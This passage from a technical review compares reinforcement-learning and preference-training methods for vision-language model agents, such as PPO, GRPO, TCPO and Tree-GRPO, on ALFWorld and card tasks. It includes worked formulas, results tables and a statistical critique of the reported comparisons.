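The error is positive if the step went better than the critic expected. Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the usual companion to PPO, adds up this error and the later ones with shrinking weights:

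Aₜ = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The estimation parameter λ lies between 0 and 1. It is unrelated to the thought weight w, which Zhai and colleagues write as λ.

An early action can receive very little credit for a success. Suppose a 50-step episode ends in success with a reward of 50, and a new critic predicts zero everywhere. The only nonzero error is at the last step, where it is 50. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, each step back multiplies this error by 0.9405, so its weight at the first step is 0.9405⁴⁹, or about 0.05. The last action gets an advantage of 50 and the first gets about 2.5, even if the agent succeeded because its first move was to the right cabinet.

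Setting λ to 1 raises the first action's weight to 0.61, but the estimate then includes nearly all the randomness in the other 49 steps, so training takes more episodes to average it out. At λ = 0, the advantage is the critic's error at the current step, which is useless until the critic predicts well.

A trained critic reduces the number of steps between an action and the signal that credits it. After training on a few successes, it predicts a high value when the agent is holding a chilled mug, so the action that chills the mug immediately produces a positive error δ. This error has the same form as a shaped reward with V as the potential, so the critic learns from experience the potential that a designer would otherwise write by hand. It can't learn this if the agent almost never succeeds, so the small subgoal rewards in ALFWorld help.

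### What RL4VLM achieved

The table gives the success rates that Zhai and colleagues reported in 2024, taken from the peak of each training curve.

| Task | SFT | PPO with thoughts | PPO without thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number line | 24.8% | 89.4% | 26.9% |
| EZPoints | 23.0% | 50.0% | 29.9% |
| Points24 | 2.6% | 2.3% | 0% |
| Blackjack | 23.1% | 40.2% | 40.4% |
| GymCards average | 18.4% | 45.5% | 24.3% |
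| ALFWorld | 17.7% | 21.7% | 16.3% |

PPO worked well on the short card tasks but made little difference on the two tasks that need long sequences of actions. The ALFWorld gain was also uneven, as success at cooling an object rose from 0 to 18.8 per cent while success at moving two objects fell from 28.6 to 18.0 per cent. Zhai and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on ALFWorld to its mixture of tasks and much larger choice of actions.

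Written thoughts improved scores in every environment except blackjack, where the model has only two actions. The version without thoughts started from a separate SFT model trained on replies without thoughts, so its lower scores reflect differences in both SFT and PPO.

### Policy updates per token, values per step

The thought weight is hard to set because the best value changes from model to model. Bredis, Dereka and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Vision-Language Model Training with Reinforcement Learning in Synthetic Worlds*, tested this on OneRoom, a navigation task in the simple 3D simulator MiniWorld. The table gives the average and standard deviation of success over four runs.

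| Method | Qwen2-VL 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|
| RL4VLM, w = 0.35 | 98% ± 0 | 55% ± 38 |
| RL4VLM, w = 0.5 | 93% ± 7 | 82% ± 14 |
| VL-DAC | 98% ± 2 | 93% ± 5 |

VL-DAC (vision-language decoupled actor-critic), the paper's own method, has no thought weight. It computes a ratio ρ for each token, clips each ratio separately, and averages the results over the reply. In the earlier example, the thoughts gained 0.5 in log-probability. Spread evenly over 50 tokens, that is 0.01 each, so each thought token's ratio is about 1.01, well within the clipping limit. The action tokens have their own clipping range, however long the thoughts are.

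The critic instead predicts one value per environment step, and all the tokens in a reply share the resulting advantage. A critic that predicted a value after every token would have to estimate future reward halfway through a sentence, when nothing in the environment has changed. Credit would also have to be assigned across far more positions. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95 applied per token, the temporal-difference error at the end of a 100-token reply would contribute to the first token's advantage with a weight of about 0.002.

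VL-DAC also includes three stabilising measures. The critic trains alone before the policy starts to change, its errors don't alter the VLM's parameters, and a KL penalty discourages large policy changes. Bredis and colleagues added the same measures to RL4VLM in the main comparison, which makes it fairer. But their RL4VLM curves average over several thought weights, some of them poor. With a good thought weight, RL4VLM matched VL-DAC on Qwen2-VL in OneRoom, so VL-DAC's main advantage there is avoiding the search for that weight.

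Bredis and colleagues also compared VL-DAC with LOOP, a method that has no critic and compares each rollout's total reward with the average of the others. On four MiniWorld tasks with sparse rewards, LOOP levelled off early while VL-DAC kept improving. On the two hardest tasks, VL-DAC's success rate in the plotted curves stayed at or below roughly 40 per cent in FourRooms and 35 per cent in WallGap. They acknowledge that VL-DAC struggles when rewards are very sparse, and they did not test it on continuous robot control.

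The paper also tests whether training in a lightweight simulator improves a model on other tasks. After training in ALFWorld, Qwen2-VL's score on BALROG, a set of video games, rose from 3.9 to 6.0 per cent when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The paper describes this as a gain of more than 50 per cent, which is correct in relative terms, but the final score is still very low. On route-planning questions from VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos, accuracy rose from 30.9 to 32.5 per cent in a single run.

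A short run of 2,000 steps on WebShop had mixed effects on VisualWebBench, a test of web page understanding. The captioning score rose from 27.8 to 29.3, while question answering fell from 71.4 to 70.3. General image understanding hardly changed after training in ALFWorld or MiniWorld. The transfer is small, but the training evidently didn't damage the model's other abilities. Such damage is a concern when PPO updates a VLM on one narrow task.

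### Advantages for turns and then for tokens

VL-DAC treats every token in a reply as equally responsible for the outcome. *VAGEN* (Wang, Zhang et al., 2025) instead estimates advantages at two levels. It computes an advantage for each turn (a reply and the observation that follows), then passes it down to the tokens, with separate discount factors between turns and within them. A useful action can thus get credit from much later in the episode without that credit shrinking at each of the thousands of tokens in between.

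VAGEN also controls what the model writes before it acts. In its fullest form, the model describes the current state, reasons about what to do and predicts the next state. The tests cover five tasks: two grid puzzles, navigation in 3D, robot manipulation and redrawing an image as vector graphics. A VLM with 3 billion parameters had these average scores:

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.21 |
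| Trained to write only the action | 0.28 |
| Trained with free-form thoughts | 0.67 |
| Trained to describe the state and predict the next one | 0.76 |
| The same, with two-level advantages and a reward for accurate descriptions | 0.82 |

GPT-5 scored 0.75 without training on these tasks. The scores combine success rates with measures of image similarity from the drawing task. The last row adds two changes at once, so it doesn't show how much the two-level advantages contributed.

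The gap between 0.28 and 0.67 is stronger evidence that written thoughts help than the 5-point difference Zhai and colleagues found in ALFWorld. Descriptions in ordinary language worked well in general, but manipulation tasks needed exact coordinates in a fixed format.

### Training without a critic

GRPO drops the critic altogether. The model runs a group of K rollouts of the same task from the same starting state, and each rollout's reward Rᵢ is compared with the rest of the group:

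Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

GRPO gives every step in a rollout the same advantage and updates the policy with PPO's clipped objective. Suppose eight rollouts contain two successes worth 1 and six failures worth 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. If only one rollout succeeds, its advantage rises to +2.65, so GRPO gives more weight to a rare success than to a common one.

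This saves the memory and computation a large critic needs and avoids the errors of a badly trained one. But it brings back the crude credit assignment of trajectory-wise DPO.

GiGPO (group-in-group policy optimisation) also compares individual actions, by finding situations that occur in several rollouts and comparing what followed. Suppose two agents reach the fridge with a warm mug. If one opens the fridge and later succeeds, while the other walks away and fails, GiGPO gives opening the fridge a higher advantage at that step. The method works best when situations recur exactly, as they often do in text. A moving camera rarely produces the same image twice, so a visual agent may need another way to recognise a repeated situation.

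Whether GRPO beats PPO is less clear than many results tables suggest. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (Yang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) lists PPO at 54.4 per cent and GRPO at 72.8 per cent on the text version of ALFWorld, both with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 language model. For the same model, *SAPO* (2026) also lists GRPO at 72.8 per cent but lists PPO at 93.0 per cent. *Progress- and Reliability-Oriented Group Policy Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also gives the 54.4 per cent figure, and states that it comes from earlier reports, not a new run.

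Successive papers therefore seem to have reused an old and possibly poorly tuned PPO result. The GRPO results in the first two papers are the same for all six task types, so they probably also come from a single source, and PPO's 20-point lead may not come from matched runs. However, the figures show that a method can beat the usual PPO baseline by 30 points and still do worse than a well-tuned PPO.

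### When every rollout fails

If all eight rollouts in a group fail, every reward equals the group mean, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient. The same happens when all eight succeed, but that does less harm. At a success rate of 20 per cent, all eight fail 17 per cent of the time, and at 2 per cent this rises to 85 per cent.

Success rates can easily be this low on long tasks. If a task needs ten correct actions in a row and the model gets each one right half the time, it succeeds about once in 1,000 attempts. With groups of eight, the first success would take about 128 groups on average. GiGPO doesn't help, because when every attempt in a group fails, every situation in that group also leads to zero reward.

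PPO is less prone to vanishing advantages, because a failed attempt can still score below the critic's prediction. But a critic that has hardly ever seen a success predicts values close to zero, so the advantages of failed attempts still vanish.

Yang and colleagues' method, CovGPO, gets a training signal from groups in which every rollout fails by counting new observations. A rollout's coverage is the share of its steps that led to an observation new to that rollout. An agent that saw 20 new things in 50 steps has a coverage of 0.4, and one that wrote "look" 50 times has zero. For these failed groups, CovGPO computes the advantages from coverage instead of reward and multiplies them by 0.3. If any rollout in the group succeeds, it uses the ordinary reward.

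On text ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised GRPO from 72.8 to 74.5 per cent and GiGPO from 86.7 to 92.2 per cent. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle that the agent sees as images, a 3-billion-parameter VLM went from 67.1 to 73.4 per cent with GRPO and from 76.9 to 78.9 per cent with GiGPO. The smaller gains could be noise.

Coverage measures exploration and is a weak indicator of progress. An agent that explores the whole kitchen scores higher than one that quickly finds and chills the mug and then gets stuck. Yang and colleagues tested this by continuing 246 pairs of failed rollouts for 25 more steps. The rollouts with higher coverage then succeeded 4.5 per cent of the time and the others 3.3 per cent, but the difference was not statistically significant.

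That is why the method has to be used sparingly. When coverage counted in every group, GRPO's success rate fell to 68.3 per cent, below its ordinary result. Raising the multiplier from 0.3 to 0.5 cut GiGPO's success rate to 78.3 per cent, also below its result without CovGPO. A simpler alternative, running new rollouts until a group contains both successes and failures, reached 84.9 per cent with the same model but uses many more environment steps.

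### Scoring a whole plan by rules

A model can also write its whole plan at once, and a program can then score the text without carrying it out. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RoboGPT-R1*, train a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL in this way, first with SFT and then with GRPO. The reward is

R = 0.2 × format + 0.8 × (k / n)

The format score measures whether the reply has all its required parts and whether its actions exist. Here n is the length of a reference plan, and k is the length of the longest sequence of actions that appears in the same order in both the reference plan and the reply's plan, with gaps allowed.

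A reference plan might have six actions: find the mug, pick it up, find the fridge, cool the mug, find the cabinet, put the mug down. If the model moves "find the fridge" to the beginning and leaves the rest unchanged, five actions are still in the right order, so k/n is 5/6, or 0.83. The table compares this rule with two others and gives the success rates after GRPO on EB-ALFRED, a benchmark of simulated household tasks.

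| Rule for comparing plans | Score for this plan | Success on all tasks | Success on long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No GRPO (SFT only) | – | 42.0% | 26% |
| Actions that match position by position | 0.50 | 43.7% | 20% |
| Actions correct before the first mistake | 0 | 48.3% | 34% |
| Longest common sequence | 0.83 | 55.3% | 50% |

The longest common sequence gives partial credit to a plan that goes wrong and then recovers, which probably explains its large lead on long tasks. But it also gives 0.83 to the example plan, which would fail because the agent is no longer at the fridge when it tries to cool the mug. A different but equally good route through the kitchen would lose points. The formula divides by the length of the reference plan, so extra actions are not penalised and a model could raise its score by padding the plan. The rise in actual task success suggests that this did not dominate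 training.

Much of the gain also depended on the data. GRPO reached only 44.3 per cent when trained on the data already used for SFT, compared with 55.3 per cent with a larger dataset from the related ALFRED benchmark. SFT directly on that larger dataset gave 6.0 per cent, so GRPO could use loosely matching examples that were unsuitable for SFT.

The trained model solved 22.0 per cent of tasks in EB-Habitat, a simulator it had not trained on, compared with 14.7 per cent before any training. Training with this kind of reward takes no environment steps, but it can't teach the model anything about how the world responds to its actions beyond what the reference plans contain.

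### Thought collapse

An environment reward depends on the action, not on the reasoning before it. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GTR*, found that this can ruin the reasoning. They trained a VLM with RL4VLM on Points24. After a while, the model wrote the same thought, that it should append "10" to the formula, for different hands and formulas. Its sentences were still fluent but no longer had anything to do with the cards. Wei and colleagues call this thought collapse.

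LLaVA collapsed at both 7 and 13 billion parameters, and training for 30,000 steps instead of 15,000 didn't prevent it. Collapse was rare on the easier card tasks. Points24 penalises every illegal action and wrong formula, and rewards only the rare correct formula. The model therefore gets plenty of feedback about avoiding penalties but almost none that favours good reasoning over bad.

Their remedy, Guided Thought Reinforcement (GTR), brings in a second model to correct the thoughts. At each step, GPT-4o reads the agent's thought, checks it against the image and rewrites it if it contains a mistake. The agent then learns in two ways at once:

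loss = PPO loss on the action + imitation loss on the corrected thought

The corrected thoughts accumulate over the whole run, as in DAgger, so that the agent doesn't forget earlier corrections. For Points24, GPT-4o can also call a short program that finds formulas that equal 24. The program ends an episode early once the hand becomes unsolvable.

| Method | Points24 |
|---|---|
| SFT | 3.0% |
| RL4VLM | 2.5% |
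| GPT-4o | 2.5% |
| Imitating corrected thoughts, without PPO | 11.0% |
| GPT-4o with the formula program | 13.5% |
| GTR | 17.5% |

Most of the gain over RL4VLM came from imitation, and PPO added another 6.5 points. With PPO, the agent also did better than its corrector, which it didn't do with imitation alone. But the method depends heavily on the quality of the corrections. When GPT-4o had no formula program, the agent didn't improve. Gradually reducing the weight on imitation during training also failed, because the thoughts began to collapse again.

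In ALFWorld, Wei and colleagues removed the text description of the scene so that the agent had to rely on the image. RL4VLM then succeeded in 4 per cent of tasks, slightly less than the 6 per cent of the SFT model it started from. GTR reached 17 per cent, a clear improvement over RL4VLM, although a different VLM (MiniGPT-4) reached 16 per cent just by imitating a scripted expert.

It would take less compute to have a VLM score each thought and add the score to the reward. Wei and colleagues tried this on Points24, and the total reward rose but success did not improve. VAGEN, however, did benefit from a set of changes that included rewards for accurate descriptions. One likely reason is that VAGEN's judge compares the description with the simulator's record of the true state, whereas a judge given only the image can make the same mistakes as the agent. VAGEN's good results with free-form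 thoughts also suggest that rewarding only the outcome does not always lead to collapse.

Collapse can be hard to notice. A common check is entropy, which measures how varied the model's output is. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that entropy can stay high while the reasoning loses its connection to the input, a failure it calls template collapse. Let X be the input and Z the reasoning. The total variety of the reasoning splits into two parts:

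H(Z) = I(X; Z) + H(Z|X)

The first part, mutual information, measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. The second, H(Z|X), measures the variety that remains when the input stays the same. An agent that writes "I should check the next place carefully" in twenty different wordings, whatever the input, has a high H(Z|X) and almost no mutual information.

*RAGEN-2* estimates mutual information by testing how well each piece of reasoning can be matched to the input that produced it. This measure fell early in training while entropy rose. A researcher can run a similar test by hand by shuffling the thoughts from ten different scenes and checking whether a reader can match each one to its scene. Another warning sign is that the reasoning became steadily shorter in all eight environments tested. Filtering the training data by an estimate of its signal-to-noise ratio slowed the decline.

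### Results from 2026

Online training now produces much larger gains on small visual tasks than RL4VLM did. *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive* (2026) trained VLM agents with GRPO over many turns. Success rose from 1.6 to 81.3 per cent on EZPoints, from 13.5 to 80.4 per cent in Sokoban, and from 15.6 to 78.1 per cent in FrozenLake, where the agent must cross a grid without falling into a hole. The trained agents also became more accurate at answering questions about what was in the picture, and improved more than models trained with SFT. Yang and colleagues' best result in Sokoban was slightly higher, at 84.4 per cent, and came from adding CovGPO to a method that compares steps with the same recent history.

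The highest scores on household tasks come from agents that read text. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) reached 96.1 per cent on text ALFWorld with a 7-billion-parameter language model, 18.5 points above GRPO. These methods could in principle train a VLM too, but the text agent is given the name of every visible object and does not have to recognise objects in images. This advantage is clear in the RL4VLM results, which fell from about 22 per cent in ALFWorld with both images and text descriptions to 4 per cent when Wei and colleagues removed the descriptions.

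## Comparisons on household and card tasks

In 2025, Jiao and colleagues compared preference training directly with PPO on a VLM agent. Their method, TCPO (thought-centric preference optimisation), starts from the same type of LLaVA model and the same 45,000 SFT examples as RL4VLM, the PPO method of Zhai and colleagues. Both methods are online, meaning that they collect their own episodes as they train, so this is a better test of preferences against rewards than a comparison between PPO and offline DPO. In ALFWorld, TCPO reached a success rate of 26.7 per cent and PPO 20.0 per cent, but weaknesses in the evaluation leave it unclear whether TCPO is better.

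### How TCPO forms its pairs

The model runs episodes of up to 50 steps, and a program scores each episode on success and on admissible actions. Success counts as 1 or 0, so two failed episodes can differ in score only through their share of admissible actions. The program uses a discount factor to spread each score over the episode's steps. It then pairs higher-scoring steps with lower-scoring ones from episodes sorted by the six task types.

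In the paper's definition, both steps in a pair share the same history, as if the agent had tried two actions in one situation, but the training procedure doesn't require this. It draws a stored history at random and compares it with every other history in the buffer that it can be paired with. One step might come from an agent holding a chilled mug, and the other from an agent in a different kitchen that hasn't found a mug yet.

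### A loss on the thoughts

Jiao and colleagues argue that an agent's decisions come from its written reasoning, so TCPO trains the thoughts and leaves the action tokens largely alone. Let h be the history, T the thought and a the action. Each step gets the score

score = p(a|T) × log(π(T|h) / π_ref(T, a|h))

and the loss on a pair is

−log σ(β × (score of the better step − score of the worse step))

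The factor p(a|T) is the probability the model gives to the action after writing the thought. TCPO treats it as a fixed weight. If the model writes that the mug is warm and then gives "go to fridge 1" a probability of 0.98, the thought gets almost its full update. If the model writes something vague and gives its chosen action a probability of 0.5, the update is about half as strong. The weight works the same way on the losing side, so a bad thought followed by a low-probability action is penalised less.

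This weighting is an approximation. The derivation adds log p(a|T) to the log-ratio, but the final loss multiplies the log-ratio by p(a|T). The two versions agree when p(a|T) is 1. Most action probabilities in training were close to 1 with the weighting, while a noticeable number fell below 0.9 without it. The approximation therefore seems reasonable during training, although the weighting may have helped raise the probabilities.

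Training the thoughts also changes parameters that the model uses to choose actions. After 2,000 training steps, a version with no safeguard often reasoned plausibly and then wrote an invalid action that had nothing to do with the reasoning. TCPO therefore adds a penalty for the better step in each pair:

penalty = κ × |π(a|T) − π_ref(a|T)|

The penalty is 0.038 when κ = 0.1, the reference model gives the action a probability of 0.98, and the trained model gives it 0.60. Jiao and colleagues also tried a KL divergence for this penalty, but training converged less well.

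### The missing normalising term

TCPO's derivation follows DPO's, with an action value Q in place of the reward, but like D3PO's, it omits the normalising term Z(h). With this term, an action's credit is Q(h, a) − β log Z(h) instead of Q(h, a). The omission is harmless if both steps in a pair share a history, but TCPO allows pairs with different histories. The loss can then reward an action just because the agent was already in a good position.

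For example, suppose one agent is at the cabinet with the chilled mug and wastes a step by writing "look", but later succeeds. Another agent is still searching for a mug and opens the most promising drawer, but later fails. Suppose β is 0.1 and each agent has only two possible actions, equally likely under the reference model. The first agent could instead put the mug in the cabinet, which has an invented value of 0.9, and the second could instead open a worse drawer, which has an invented value of 0.1.

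| Situation and action | Value Q | β log Z | Correct credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the chilled mug: "look" | 0.70 | 0.84 | −0.14 |
| Still searching: open the best drawer | 0.20 | 0.16 | +0.04 |

Without the normalising term, the target gap in the loss is 0.50 in favour of "look", but the correct gap is 0.18 in favour of opening the drawer. Training on this pair would therefore make the reasoning behind a wasted move more probable and the reasoning behind a good one less probable. Such errors partly cancel over many varied pairs, but TCPO's short runs provide few episodes to average over.

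### Results on cards and household tasks

Jiao and colleagues reran PPO with the original settings. The table includes their results and the higher averages that Zhai and colleagues first published.

| Task | SFT | PPO, first published | PPO, rerun | TCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number line | 24.8% | 89.4% | 89.4% | 70.0% |
| EZPoints | 23.0% | 50.0% | 35.0% | 50.0% |
| Points24 | 2.6% | 2.3% | 7.0% | 11.1% |
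| Blackjack | 23.1% | 40.2% | 39.3% | 40.3% |
| GymCards average | 18.4% | 45.5% | 42.7% | 42.9% |
| ALFWorld | 17.7% | 21.7% | 20.0% | 26.7% |

On the card tasks, TCPO and the PPO rerun have almost equal averages, but their results on individual tasks differ widely. PPO was 19.4 points ahead on the number line, where the agent immediately loses a point of reward for every wrong move. Even a small network trained with PPO on image features reached 87.1 per cent there. This fits the argument that preference pairs are most useful when rewards are sparse. TCPO's 15-point lead on EZPoints is harder to interpret, because PPO's first published result equals TCPO's.

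TCPO also used different preference scores for the card games. Jiao and colleagues say these scores combine game completion with "strategic depth metrics". They don't give the formula, so another group couldn't reproduce this part of the comparison exactly.

On ALFWorld, plain DPO reached 18.8 per cent and D3PO 22.1 per cent. TCPO reached 23.0 per cent with only the action-probability weighting and 23.1 per cent with only the penalty, so each component alone added only about one point to D3PO. Applying them one after the other gave 24.5 per cent, and the full method, which uses them together, reached 26.7 per cent. It is unclear how the DPO and D3PO baselines differ, since the paper identifies its DPO baseline with a step-wise loss whose derivation comes from D3PO.

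### Problems in the comparison

The paper reports PPO's average on GymCards as 42.7 per cent in one table and 32.8 per cent in another. PPO's four individual results average 42.7. TCPO leads PPO by 0.2 points if the average is 42.7 and by 10.1 points if it is 32.8. At 42.7 per cent, PPO is well ahead of D3PO (35.6 per cent) and plain DPO (31.5 per cent), but at 32.8 it falls behind D3PO.

The claim that TCPO learns faster rests on the number of steps each method needed to reach two success rates in ALFWorld:

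| Method | Steps to 18% success | Steps to 20% success |
|---|---|---|
| TCPO | 400 | 620 |
| DPO | 580 | 670 |
| PPO | 650 | 810 |

The SFT model already succeeded 17.7 per cent of the time, so reaching 18 per cent required almost no improvement. At the 20 per cent mark, TCPO's lead over DPO was only 50 steps, the length of one failed episode. DPO's average of 18.8 per cent seems inconsistent with a curve that reached 20 per cent. Both figures can be correct if the curve later fell, but then the DPO average is not a peak, whereas Zhai and colleagues reported peaks for PPO.

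It is also unclear what unit these steps are in. PPO with the original settings collects 1,024 environment steps before its first update, so if the table counts environment steps, PPO reached both thresholds before training had changed the model. TCPO's settings also list 1,000 samples before training starts. Either the table uses another unit or it mostly records chance variation. The same uncertainty affects the published learning curves for the first 2,000 steps, because if these are environment steps, PPO updated the model only once in that time.

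The tuning favoured TCPO because Jiao and colleagues tried four values of κ on the same ALFWorld tasks they used to report success, but left PPO at its original settings.

| κ | ALFWorld success |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 13.3% |
| 0.01 | 20.8% |
| 0.1 | 26.7% |
| 1 | 18.8% |

These four results average 19.9 per cent, almost exactly PPO's 20.0. Two of the four are below PPO, and the lowest is below the SFT model. Success therefore depends heavily on κ, although the paper describes the method as highly robust. Tuning both methods on one set of tasks and comparing them on another would have been a fairer test.

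Jiao and colleagues measured success on the episodes that the agent collected during training. They used no separate test tasks, explaining that an online method doesn't need them. This is a reasonable way to track learning, and Zhai and colleagues also took their success rates from training curves. However, it doesn't show how either agent would do in new rooms, which ALFWorld's unseen tasks are meant to test.

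The prompts may have differed too. TCPO's printed prompt includes instructions to reflect on past actions and keep the output to 60 words, and Zhai and colleagues' prompt has neither. If the PPO rerun used the original prompt, some of TCPO's lead could come from the extra instructions. The TCPO paper also states that the agent receives no description of the scene beyond what it perceives itself, but both of its printed prompts include the simulator's text description. The discrepancy matters because PPO did far worse without that description in Wei and colleagues' experiments.

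### How much of the gap could be chance

If an agent's true success rate is p and it attempts n independent episodes, the standard error of its measured rate is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The table applies this to a true rate of 25 per cent. The last column gives the standard error of the difference between two such agents' measured rates, which is larger because both measurements contain noise.

| Episodes per agent | Standard error of the rate | Range containing 95% of results | Standard error of a difference |
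|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.1 points | 13–37% | 8.7 points |
| 134 | 3.7 points | 18–32% | 5.3 points |
| 200 | 3.1 points | 19–31% | 4.3 points |
| 1,000 | 1.4 points | 22–28% | 1.9 points |

Zhai and colleagues averaged success over 200 episodes. If both rates in the TCPO comparison also came from 200 episodes, the 6.7-point lead would have a standard error of 4.2 points and a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −1.6 to 15 points. Each method would need roughly 300 episodes for the interval around a lead of this size to exclude zero, and about 620 for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true lead this large. The real uncertainty is greater, because these calculations leave out differences between training runs.

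Each success rate reported for TCPO may be based on fewer than 200 episodes. Its runs lasted 2,000 to 3,000 sampling steps. At about 45 steps per episode, as in the SFT data, 3,000 steps make about 67 episodes, or about 330 over five random seeds. The agent changed during those episodes, so the success rate at any one stage of training would come from far fewer.

The results for the six types of ALFWorld task also suggest small samples. Every one of them matches a simple fraction:

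| Task type | PPO, rerun | TCPO | Matching fraction for TCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object | 36.9% | 41.7% | 5/12 |
| Move two objects | 20.6% | 27.3% | 3/11 |
| Examine under a lamp | 15.1% | 33.3% | 1/3 |
| Clean and place | 10.0% | 25.0% | 1/4 |
| Heat and place | 17.0% | 28.6% | 2/7 |
| Cool and place | 5.6% | 5.9% | 1/17 |

Larger samples can produce the same percentages, for example 10 successes in 24 attempts. But only about a tenth of percentages between 0 and 50, written to one decimal place, match a fraction with a denominator of 17 or less. All six rates would be very unlikely to match if each were an average over hundreds of episodes. TCPO's largest lead, on examining objects under a lamp, could be based on a handful of attempts.

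Choosing the best of four κ settings raises the expected result further. Suppose all four had a true success rate of 20 per cent and the researchers tested each on 200 episodes. The best would score about 22.9 per cent on average by luck alone. With 60 episodes each, it would score about 25.3 per cent. TCPO may be better than PPO, but this experiment can't distinguish a real advantage from a combination of luck and tuning.

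### One search, three ways to learn from it

Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide a better-controlled comparison in *SEEA-R1*, and it favours reward-based training. They trained Qwen2.5-VL 7B in the visual version of ALFWorld and tested it on the 134 unseen tasks. They generated the training data with Monte Carlo tree search, as in MCTS-EP, with a group of up to five candidate actions in each situation.

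For DPO, Tian and colleagues paired better and worse actions from the same situation. Candidate actions in a group share the same history, so these pairs don't have TCPO's problem with the normalising term. Tian and colleagues' own method, Tree-GRPO, applies GRPO's advantage formula to the values of the actions in a group rather than to the rewards of whole rollouts.

Suppose five actions have values of 0.6, 0.2, 0.2, 0 and 0. Their advantages are about +1.83, 0, 0, −0.91 and −0.91. Tree-GRPO pushes up the probability of the best action, pushes down the probabilities of the two worst, and does neither for the two average ones. A DPO pair might contain only the best action and one of the worst, and the loss would be the same if their values were 0.6 and 0.5 instead of 0.6 and 0.

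The peak success rates were:

| Training on search data | Peak success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|
| SFT on good trajectories | 16.8% |
| DPO | 25.4% |
| Tree-GRPO | 32.5% |

The model started at around 12 per cent, so all three methods helped. Tree-GRPO beat DPO by 7.1 points, with a standard error of about 5.5 points if we treat the two results as independent samples of 134 tasks. Its curve also stayed above DPO's throughout training, which is some further evidence of an advantage, although every point on the curves comes from the same tasks.

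The three methods used the same learning rate, batch size and number of training samples per round. But a sample was an action for Tree-GRPO, a pair of actions for DPO and a whole trajectory for SFT, so the methods did not train on equal amounts of data. A shared learning rate also doesn't guarantee that each method performed near its best.

Tian and colleagues attribute DPO's lower result to its reliance on fixed, previously collected data, but they used newly collected data in every round of training. A more likely reason is that DPO ignores the size of the differences between actions, but the experiment doesn't test this.

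The paper's main table shows a much wider gap, with 36 per cent for Tree-GRPO and 11 per cent for a model trained with SFT and DPO. That DPO figure is no better than the untrained model's, so the peaks above are a fairer comparison. The table also lists RL4VLM at 21 per cent on unseen tasks, but that result comes from RL4VLM's training episodes.

Larger batches mattered at least as much as the choice of method. Doubling the samples per round to 1,024 and raising the batch size from 128 to 512 increased Tree-GRPO's score from 32.5 to 41.8 per cent. Tian and colleagues didn't report a DPO run with these larger settings. They also trained fresh copies of the base model to imitate the good actions from successive rounds of Tree-GRPO. The best copy reached about 27 per cent, slightly above DPO's peak, but later rounds didn't reliably produce better training data.

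Neither DPO nor Tree-GRPO carried over well to other environments. On EmbodiedEval, a test with different scenes and tasks, the untrained model scored 18.3 per cent. Tree-GRPO raised this to 19.9 per cent, while DPO and SFT each lowered it to 16.8 per cent. The model trained with Tree-GRPO also lost some general ability. Its score fell from 58 to 48.5 on MMMU, a test of academic questions with images, and from 888 to 766 on reading text in images, but it rose on a test of visual hallucinations. There are no such results for the DPO model, so we can't tell which method preserves these abilities better.

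Tree-GRPO also depends on accurate rewards. When Tian and colleagues replaced the simulator's success signal with a reward model that learned alongside the agent, success on the visual tasks fell from 36.2 to 23.9 per cent. The agent still improved on its starting point, which suggests the method could be useful in environments without a built-in success signal.

### Preferences between whole plans

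Preference training did slightly better than GRPO in a test on written plans. Volovikova, Sorokin and colleagues (2026) split the work between two models in *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning*. A 14-billion-parameter language model turns an instruction such as "craft a furnace and then collect wood" into a plan, and a smaller agent, trained with PPO, carries it out in a game world. Plans that lead to higher success become the preferred ones in DPO pairs. The success rate was 0.21 when the planner was trained with DPO and 0.18 when it was trained with GRPO.

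These preference labels are more reliable than labels from single episodes because Volovikova and colleagues tested plans over 50 random seeds, so one lucky attempt was unlikely to decide which plan won. They nevertheless describe DPO as a light push towards plans that the agent can learn early, and don't claim that it identifies which part of a plan failed.

The 0.03 difference is small, and the planner reads only text and doesn't choose individual actions. This result resembles the near-tie between *Agentic-DPO* and GRPO in customer service. In both cases, the preference pairs compared the same kind of decision for the same instruction or situation.

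### ALFWorld results in 2026

The success rates of 20 to 27 per cent in the TCPO comparison are far below the best results on ALFWorld. Success varies widely with the agent's inputs and training, as the table shows.

| Agent | Input | Success |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, rerun by Jiao and colleagues | Image, scene description and action list | 20.0% |
| TCPO | Image, scene description and action list | 26.7% |
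| Tree-GRPO, larger batches | Image | 41.8% |
| EMMA | Image | 82%, with repeated attempts |
| MCTS-EP | Visual version of ALFWorld | 87% |
| GiGPO, 7-billion-parameter model | Text and action list | 91.8% |
| *Depth Before Breadth* | Text | 96.1% |

EMMA and MCTS-EP achieved the strongest visual results, using a language-model expert or search during training. These results show that a VLM of this size can solve most of the tasks, so a method that raises success from 20 to 27 per cent is well short of what is possible with other training data.

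*Environmental Understanding Vision-Language Model for Embodied Agent* (Bang, Bae and colleagues, 2026) uses a harder visual test. The agent must draw a box on the image around the object it will use, and it gets no object names or positions from the simulator. The test combines the 134 unseen ALFWorld tasks with freely worded versions of them, for 429 tasks in all. Training an 8-billion-parameter VLM on skills such as predicting whether an action will work raised success by 8.86 percentage points over ordinary imitation. Retrying failed actions and training with GRPO together added another 3.03 points, or 13 tasks. The GRPO stage needed no new episodes because fixed rules scored the model's answers on stored examples.

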